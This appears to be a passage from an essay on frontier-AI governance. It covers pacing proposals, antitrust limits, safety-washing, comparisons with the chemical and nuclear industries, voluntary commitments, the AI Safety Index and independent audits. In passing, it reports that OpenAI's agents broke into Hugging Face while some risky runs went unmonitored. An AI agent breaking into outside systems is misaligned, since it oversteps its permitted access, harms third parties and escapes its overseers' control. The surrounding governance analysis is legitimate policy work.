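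The letter's signatories asked for the means to slow down if that became necessary, not for an immediate slowdown. In a similarly cautious supporting statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI says that AI development may one day speed up so much that the world needs to pace it. The companies gave up nothing by signing, so the letter is weak evidence of what they will do. Its main value is that people at rival companies now know that many of their counterparts want a way to slow down, which makes it easier to start negotiating one.

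In November, Amodei outlined five principles for possible federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing frontier development more generally. For the speed limit, he suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. There is some urgency because, according to The Straits Times, METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help.

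Anthropic adopted a shorter version immediately. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically, that self-improving AI would need six more generations to become extremely dangerous. Six 14-day waits would add at most 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months.

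The head of Anthropic, a company known for caution, thinks the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but the company has voluntarily committed to only about a fifth of that. Even so, the 14-day wait may be a useful experiment. Researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, so the company loses only the extra speed the new one would have provided. If the wait slows the company only slightly, Anthropic will find it harder to argue against a longer one.

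Some critics think even a strict national rule would not be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Since the US lead over China is much shorter than that, the two countries would probably need an agreement. Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while they negotiate. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In the cost model, a rule that binds only American companies reduces their losses to each other but not to Chinese companies.

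OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different shared limit that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). It would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next fragment of text after pretraining. Developers would agree not to pass a certain score until their monitoring of AI behavior reached a set milestone.

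Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied with two objections, according to The Rupture Brief. Each company measures perplexity on its own private code, so nobody can compare the scores. Companies could also stay under the limit and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Kaplan noted that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have nearly the same pretraining score, but o1 scored much higher on Anthropic's capability index (142.5 compared with 127).

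Kaplan is probably right that a limit on one stage of training would mostly move the work to another stage. A joint limit needs a test that covers the finished model and an outsider can run. Kaplan's post mentions evaluators inside the companies, whereas neither OpenAI's perplexity essay nor Altman and Brockman's essay proposes an outside check.

### Regulatory capture and antitrust

When a large company asks for regulation, people often suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made this charge against Amodei's November plan. Amodei had already acknowledged in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that Anthropic's support for regulation attracts such accusations. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside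 Anthropic.

The charge has some force, because these rules could protect Anthropic even if Amodei is sincere. A company worth $1 trillion can easily pay for audits and host evaluators, while a new competitor might struggle to. But the waiting period would hurt the leading developers most, because it applies to the models that move the frontier, and companies behind them could use the time to catch up. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also argues that states should mostly remain free to pass stricter laws and that complying with a federal law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulator would usually want the opposite on both points.

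Lawsuits raise the share of the loss that a developer bears. In the hypothetical case, that share would have to rise from 20% to more than 65% for the developer to keep the program without help from its rivals. Liability alone is unlikely to raise it that far. Under the existing rules that Amodei supports, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, and victims may find it hard to prove such a failure when the technology is new. A small developer would also go bankrupt long before paying $50 billion. A legal requirement to carry insurance could help with smaller accidents, but no insurer could cover the largest ones.

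The companies could try to avoid legislation by agreeing to delay releases together, but antitrust law makes this risky. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. If the three leading developers agreed not to release better models for three months, customers would have fewer products to choose from, and a court might treat the agreement as an ordinary cartel.

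AI developers may not be able to defend an agreement against an antitrust challenge by showing that it was meant to improve safety. In the 1970s, a society of American engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because, under antitrust law, competition is presumed to be good for the public, and an industry can't decide otherwise. An agreement on AI safety tests would be easier to defend than one on release dates, since it wouldn't directly limit what anyone sells. But the agreements most useful for preventing a race are often the most legally doubtful.

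Companies do have some safer options. US law generally lets competitors lobby together for legislation, even legislation that would reduce competition, so a joint request like the July letter carries little risk. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. Congress could create a narrow exemption for safety agreements that a government agency supervises. Without that supervision, companies could present a cartel as a safety agreement.

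### Whether a careful company influences its rivals

Anthropic's strategy depends on influencing its competitors. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and describes how it works through hiring. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice.

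One objection is that rivals won't follow a company they distrust. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI largely because they didn't trust its leaders with AI safety, and some former employees told Nolan that personal conflict between Altman and Amodei also played a part. If OpenAI's executives believed that Anthropic exaggerates dangers to attract staff or win favorable laws, they would see a delay at Anthropic as marketing and a chance to take its customers.

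Some of Anthropic's former allies distrust it too. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the "most likely company to get everyone killed". Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic makes its rivals race toward more powerful AI as well as better safety, and that the harm outweighs the benefit if even the best safety practices are inadequate. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that the strategy works best for a company in the lead and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

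Still, rivals have copied some of Anthropic's practices. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. OpenAI partly corroborates this in a footnote to its own framework, where it says its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Anthropic also agreed to let METR assess it in October 2026, a month before OpenAI announced its own embedded assessments, though OpenAI was already under heavy pressure after the July breach.

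Distrust doesn't stop companies from copying a practice that is easy to adopt and helps with recruitment. The Race to the Top has been less successful at spreading demanding commitments. Anthropic's promise to pause was the most demanding part of its original policy, and Anthropic abandoned it before persuading the rest of the industry to match it. Independent checks will probably do more than a good example to make companies accept long delays, because a company that can verify what its rival is doing doesn't have to trust it.

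### What one developer can sustain alone

In the hypothetical case, the developer could fund the $50 million program and still accept a delay of up to seven and a half days. The real figures will differ, but a single company is most likely to keep the programs that cause little delay.

| Program | Main cost | Can one developer sustain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Near-miss reports, planted-signal drills, feedback to research leads | Salaries and staff time | Yes |
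| Anonymous channel, ombuds office, outside review of dismissals | Some loss of management control | Yes, if the board protects them |
| Stop-work authority | Short interruptions, some of them false alarms | Yes |
| Required signature before training, internal use or release | Occasional delays of weeks | Probably, if refusals are rare and well founded |
| Long waits before using a new model in research | A slower pace than rivals | Only short ones |
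| Pauses of many months, or a ceiling on capability | Loss of the company's position | No, it needs shared rules |

The programs in the first three rows face a bigger threat than competition. If a company drops its near-miss analysts, it is probably because nobody defended their small budget. Even 50 false alarms a year at $600,000 each would cost $30 million, about as much as a day and a half of delay in the hypothetical case.

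Costs and benefits are closest for the required signature. Suppose the safety lead delays one launch in five by 30 days, and this lowers the average probability of an accident across all launches by 2 percentage points. The average delay is six days, so at $20 million per day the total cost per launch is $50 million + (6 × $20 million) = $170 million, which is less than the $200 million saved. A developer can therefore sustain a selective veto, but not a month's delay for every launch.

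This works only if the lead refuses the right launches. If all the benefit comes from that one launch in five, each refusal must make an accident 10 percentage points less likely. That would save the company $1 billion, compared with the delay's cost of $600 million. But the chief executive will see that cost immediately and may never know that a refusal prevented an accident. The board should therefore agree on the conditions for a refusal before anyone knows which launch they will affect.

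Safety cases belong in the same category. Any large developer can afford to write one, but acting on its rejection may cost as much as any other refusal.

The last two programs and protection against the most capable state hackers all need a law or an agreement that outsiders can verify. A company can prepare for such rules without waiting for its rivals by building systems to halt its own research, giving evaluators the access they would need to check compliance, and publishing the longer delay it would accept if others did too. If it later shortens that delay, it should record the change as an exception to its safety framework and explain why to the board in writing.

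## Telling working programs from safety-washing

Safety-washing is safety activity that improves a company's reputation without changing its decisions or its risk. The safety programs that a developer can most easily sustain alone are those that require little of it, and these also make good publicity. For example, a company can publish a policy, survey its staff and appoint an ethics board without changing any release. Safety-washing is hard to spot from outside because a working program and an empty one produce much the same documents.

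### How safety activity comes apart from safety

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the classic explanation in 1977. Organizations need the approval of regulators, customers and the public, so they adopt the departments and procedures that people expect of a responsible organization. Those procedures often get in the way of daily work. To keep the approval without disrupting the work, an organization can keep the procedures on paper and let staff work as before. People don't check closely because they assume that others are acting properly.

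Suppose a developer sets up a review board after an embarrassing incident. Its members are serious and write careful reports, but the launch calendar sets no deadline for the board's response, so the reports arrive after the decision. The press office describes the board truthfully to journalists, even though the board has no effect on when models ship.

Vague laws encourage safety-washing. The sociologist Lauren Edelman surveyed 346 American organizations for a 1992 study of civil rights law, which banned discrimination but left employers to work out what compliance meant. Many created visible symbols of compliance, such as special offices and written rules. A law that requires AI developers to write a safety framework but lets them decide its content could have a similar effect. Edelman thought such structures could still be useful, because the people hired to run them can become advocates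 for real change. A safety office created for show may therefore become effective over time.

The safety researchers Drew Rae and David Provan distinguish "safety work", meaning whatever people do in the name of safety, from the safety of the work itself. For example, a construction crew might fill in its risk form every morning by copying yesterday's. The form reassures managers and would help the company in court, but the crew does the job exactly as before. The Nimrod safety case was expensive, and it too provided reassurance without changing how the work was done.

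The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine AI companies, describes a possible case of safety-washing at Meta. Meta's written whistleblowing policy scores reasonably well, but the institute thinks the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. An employee deciding whether to speak up will probably pay more attention to that enforcement than to the policy.

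### Two industries that policed themselves

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the US public with a favorable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 by requiring every member to adopt Responsible Care, a set of codes containing more than 100 management practices.

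The codes required companies to carry out certain activities but set no specific results for them to achieve. They required "ongoing reduction" of waste, for example, but a company could choose its own target and meet it by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". For most of the 1990s, the association expelled no members for falling short.

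King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this worked. They used pollution reports from 3,606 US chemical facilities between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members polluted more than comparable companies when the program began, and then improved more slowly than non-members.

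The gap stopped being statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. That check has little power, because it relies on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully. It is safer to conclude that the program didn't speed up improvement than that it slowed it down. Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the industry, so a member could truthfully advertise a large improvement that had nothing to do with Responsible Care.

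In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later reported a worse result. They followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for the kinds of company that choose to join. They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year at the time, so this equals losing nearly four years of progress.

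But the same two economists found that the program prevented accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership cut accidents by 69%, or about 3 a year per 100 plants. A different statistical method gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The contrast is plausibly because an accident can damage the owner's plant and make the news, while steady pollution does neither. It would therefore be unfair to call all of Responsible Care safety-washing. The program seems to have worked better where companies already had their own reasons to prevent harm.

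The US nuclear industry built a stricter system after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sent teams of about 20 people, many of them borrowed from other utilities, to each site every two years. The teams spent two weeks watching how people ran the plant, then graded it from 1 (best) to 5. At a private meeting each year, INPO's president read out every plant's grade to the chief executives of all the utilities, and anyone whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. Plants with good grades paid lower insurance premiums.

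INPO could also turn to the NRC, the regulator that later kept Millstone's reactors shut. In the 1980s, INPO's inspectors kept finding serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. After the NRC shut the plant down, the owner submitted a restart plan. An industry panel that INPO had convened condemned the plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs.

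| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspection** | Companies graded themselves | Outside teams watched staff at work |
| **Consequences of doing badly** | An offer of help | Embarrassment before peers, higher premiums, possible action by the regulator |
| **Effect of one member's accident on the rest** | A worse reputation | A threat to the whole industry's survival |

The political scientist Joseph Rees concluded in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* that INPO had been highly successful. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer. However, every utility joined, so there is no comparison group, and the government was tightening its own rules at the same time. The two industries also differed in other ways. King and Lenox point out that there were fewer utilities than chemical companies, and that regulation limited competition between the utilities.

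The last row of the table may matter most. Chemical companies shared a reputation, but a trade association can protect a reputation by influencing public opinion instead of reducing pollution. Nuclear utilities were much less able to do that, because another meltdown could have closed plants whose operators had done nothing wrong.

This arrangement may not last as new companies enter the industry. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of nine companies in a government program for new reactors had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers. Many of the new reactor companies come from Silicon Valley, and some see INPO as red tape. The NRC is also planning fewer inspections, partly because its chair considers the industry's own safety culture very strong. If new companies stay out while the NRC inspects less, INPO will lose some of what made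 it effective.

Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, but so far its voluntary programs look more like Responsible Care. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) argues that industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum could play an important part in AI safety, as similar bodies have in aviation and nuclear power. That seems right as long as somebody inspects the members and a poor result has consequences for them.

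### Five tests for an outsider

These differences suggest some questions that a journalist, investor or prospective employee could ask about any safety program.

1. **Has it ever delayed or changed a product?** A program that changes decisions should eventually inconvenience somebody.
2. **Was the rule fixed before the result was known?** A company that sets the pass mark after seeing the score can always pass.
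3. **Can someone independent see the records?** Otherwise the public has only the company's description of its own work.
4. **Are bad results published?** If every published result is good, readers can't tell whether the company is safe or selective.
5. **Who pays when the program is ignored?** If nobody does, the program depends on everyone's good intentions lasting through a bad quarter.

A record without delayed launches can mean that nothing needed stopping, so the first test takes time. Suppose a working program would delay one launch in five, while an empty one would delay none. A working program would get through three launches without a delay about half the time (0.8³), so three such launches are only weak evidence that a program is empty. It would get through ten only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). After ten, an outsider who initially considered the two equally likely should think there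 is about a 90% chance that the program is empty.

A developer can also fake a pass by blaming safety for a delay that it needed anyway to fix bugs. When OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, citing possible misuse, some researchers suspected a publicity stunt. A delay is more convincing if the company had already announced the release date or if a rival visibly gained from it. An announced date creates schedule pressure like that faced by BP's drillers and Boeing's managers.

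### Applying the tests to AI developers

The best argument for published safety frameworks is that they give employees a text to cite and let outsiders notice when it changes. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer's safety standards can stop a product. Critics say that companies tend to loosen their rules as the rules start to constrain them, and that the company itself decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI connecting a crossed threshold to a release decision, which makes the threshold close to meaningless.

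Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The company in the hypothetical case above, which loses $20 million for each day of delay, would lose that much in only 72 minutes. The penalty also gives lawyers a reason to make the framework's promises vague.

A **safety team** puts experts close to the work, and many of these teams publish useful research. But a team can publish research without having any influence over launches or enough computing power. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of superhuman AI. It dissolved the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share. Anyone joining a safety team can gauge its influence by asking what it last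 refused and what happened next.

Companies that allow **outside testing** risk having the testers find something embarrassing. Critics object that the company usually chooses the testers, the questions and the dates, as OpenAI did for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. A tester who can publish without the company's permission is much more valuable than one who can't, even if the other has better access.

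**Ethics boards** have a mixed record. In 2022, the outside ethics board of Axon, which makes Tasers, advised the company against a trial of Taser-equipped drones. After a school shooting in Texas, Axon announced plans to develop such drones for schools anyway. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project. Arguably, the board got its way, but it had to break itself up to do so and could not do that again.

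A good reason to keep staff surveys private is that people may answer more candidly if they know the results won't be published. But publishing only the good scores is advertising, which a company could avoid by choosing a few questions in advance and publishing the answers every year, whatever they show, along with the response rate. Managers can still game a score they know will be published, as they can with any proxy measure.

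A company should not fail overall because of one bad answer. The first and last tests should carry the most weight, because a company can pass the others by being open about a program that has no effect.

### What became of the voluntary commitments

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models and protect them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the text of these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company got a point only if its own public documents, as of the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised.

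The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

These numbers measure disclosure more than behavior. The companies mostly hadn't promised to publish evidence, and they have good reasons not to disclose how they protect their weights. Some of the zeros went to companies that mostly don't develop such models. A point also doesn't show that the commitment changed anything, because a company could earn it for something it would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define what counts as success and require companies to report on their progress, which would help with the second and fourth tests.

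At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a system if they couldn't sufficiently reduce its risks (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit*). The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found the following February that most of them had failed to keep the whole promise, by a strict standard that counts one missing part as a failure. Four more companies have since joined, and METR counts 12 that have published a policy, so about 60% of the 20 companies have done the part that is easiest to check.

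By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous, according to the Future of Life Institute. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that this voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had put a durable replacement in place.

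Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally may be right, but it applied just as much when the companies made the pledges. If a company keeps a pledge only until it becomes difficult to keep, outsiders can infer very little from the pledge about what the company will do under pressure.

### The AI Safety Index

The institute's latest index, published in July 2026, is the broadest public comparison of AI companies' safety practices. Institute staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged their grades. Scores run from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

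| Company | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

The weakest area was preparation for extreme risks from future AI, where no company scored above a D+. The experts also wanted OpenAI to stop letting its leaders override the Safety Advisory Group, and they couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without executives' agreement.

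The large gap between the top three and the bottom three probably reflects a real difference. Smaller gaps are less reliable evidence of one, because each expert could decide how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute doesn't publish individual grades, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

The index relies mainly on what companies choose to publish, which the institute can't verify. The institute admits that it has trouble telling a secretive company from a careless one, and that it may undervalue "crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. Some indicators also have little to do with how a company manages risk, such as whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organized by the institute itself, against building superintelligence.

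The report card's evidence stopped on June 3, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had just earned the highest risk assessment score of any company, although Anthropic and Google DeepMind received the same letter grade. The grade could still be right, because OpenAI may well have had the broadest set of tests. But the company wasn't monitoring some of its riskiest runs, and a public report card could hardly have revealed this without someone inspecting the company's internal practices.

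### Letting outsiders in

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts regularly check a company's safety claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. These auditors would examine the whole organization, including models that only employees use. They could see training records and governance documents, and interview staff.

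Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors mostly examine a particular system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. Level 2 gives them more access and covers the whole company, and the proposal calls for the leading developers to reach it soon. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do levels 3 and 4. Several of the proposal's many authors work for groups that already assess AI companies, which gives them an interest in more audits but also relevant experience.

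Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions changed. This matters more in AI than in most industries because a company could pass an audit in March and replace the model in April. Safety culture changes more slowly than models do, so auditors could examine it less often but in more depth.

Another option is to place evaluators inside companies permanently, as OpenAI has begun to do in a limited way and Dario Amodei wants the law to require. The NRC already stations its own inspectors at every nuclear plant. They can notice things a visitor would miss, such as a meeting that went badly or an alarm that has been ringing all week. But inspectors can become friends with the people they see every day, so the NRC moves them to another site after several years. An evaluator at an AI company would need a similar time limit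 and the right to report to someone outside the company without asking permission.

Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, the first US state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Anthropic's framework already includes commitments to third-party audits. The European Union addresses culture more directly. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, asks them to promote a healthy risk culture. It suggests several signs of one:

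- Leaders explain the safety framework to staff.
- Staff can challenge decisions about serious risks.
- Incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and the people who assess risks have enough independence.
- Anonymous surveys show that staff feel able to raise concerns and know how to do it.
- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report.

The last sign is the most useful because it requires the company to have done something. A company could produce most of the others with a good speech and a carefully worded survey. An auditor could test the last one by picking ten reports at random and finding out what happened to each.

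### When the audit becomes a ceremony

Audits, like the safety programs they examine, can be carried out without improving safety. The accounting scholar Michael Power described this in the 1990s as a "ritual of verification". Auditors can check that a company has a procedure much more easily than they can check that the procedure works, so they check that it exists. Companies then produce the documents that auditors like to see, and both sides can do their jobs conscientiously without anyone looking at the danger. Kroll and colleagues think much of current AI model auditing is a ritual of this kind, because nobody has shown that it leads to safer outcomes.

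Responsible Care is the clearest warning that outside certification may not make a program work. From 2005, its members had to be certified by an outside auditor rather than assess themselves. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with other companies at 821 plants and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents. Neither result rules out a small benefit. But the auditors certified management systems, not emissions, so a plant with good paperwork could pass while still polluting heavily.

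Audits are also less reliable when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors routinely reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues gave some factories randomly assigned auditors paid from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements to check them. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

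This unusually good evidence suggests that outside audits can work if the auditor has nothing to gain from a favorable finding. But judging whether a developer would listen to a warning is harder than measuring smoke, so AI auditors would have more room for honest error and generous interpretation. They would also have few potential clients, and losing one could ruin a small auditing firm.

Brundage and colleagues worry that AI audits could turn into a "checkbox exercise". They want auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before taking a job at a company they have audited, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, modeled on the one that inspects the auditors of US public companies. This body could repeat a few randomly chosen audits itself, as was done in Gujarat. With only a dozen or so developers, two repeats a year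 would give any auditor who misreported a real chance of being caught.
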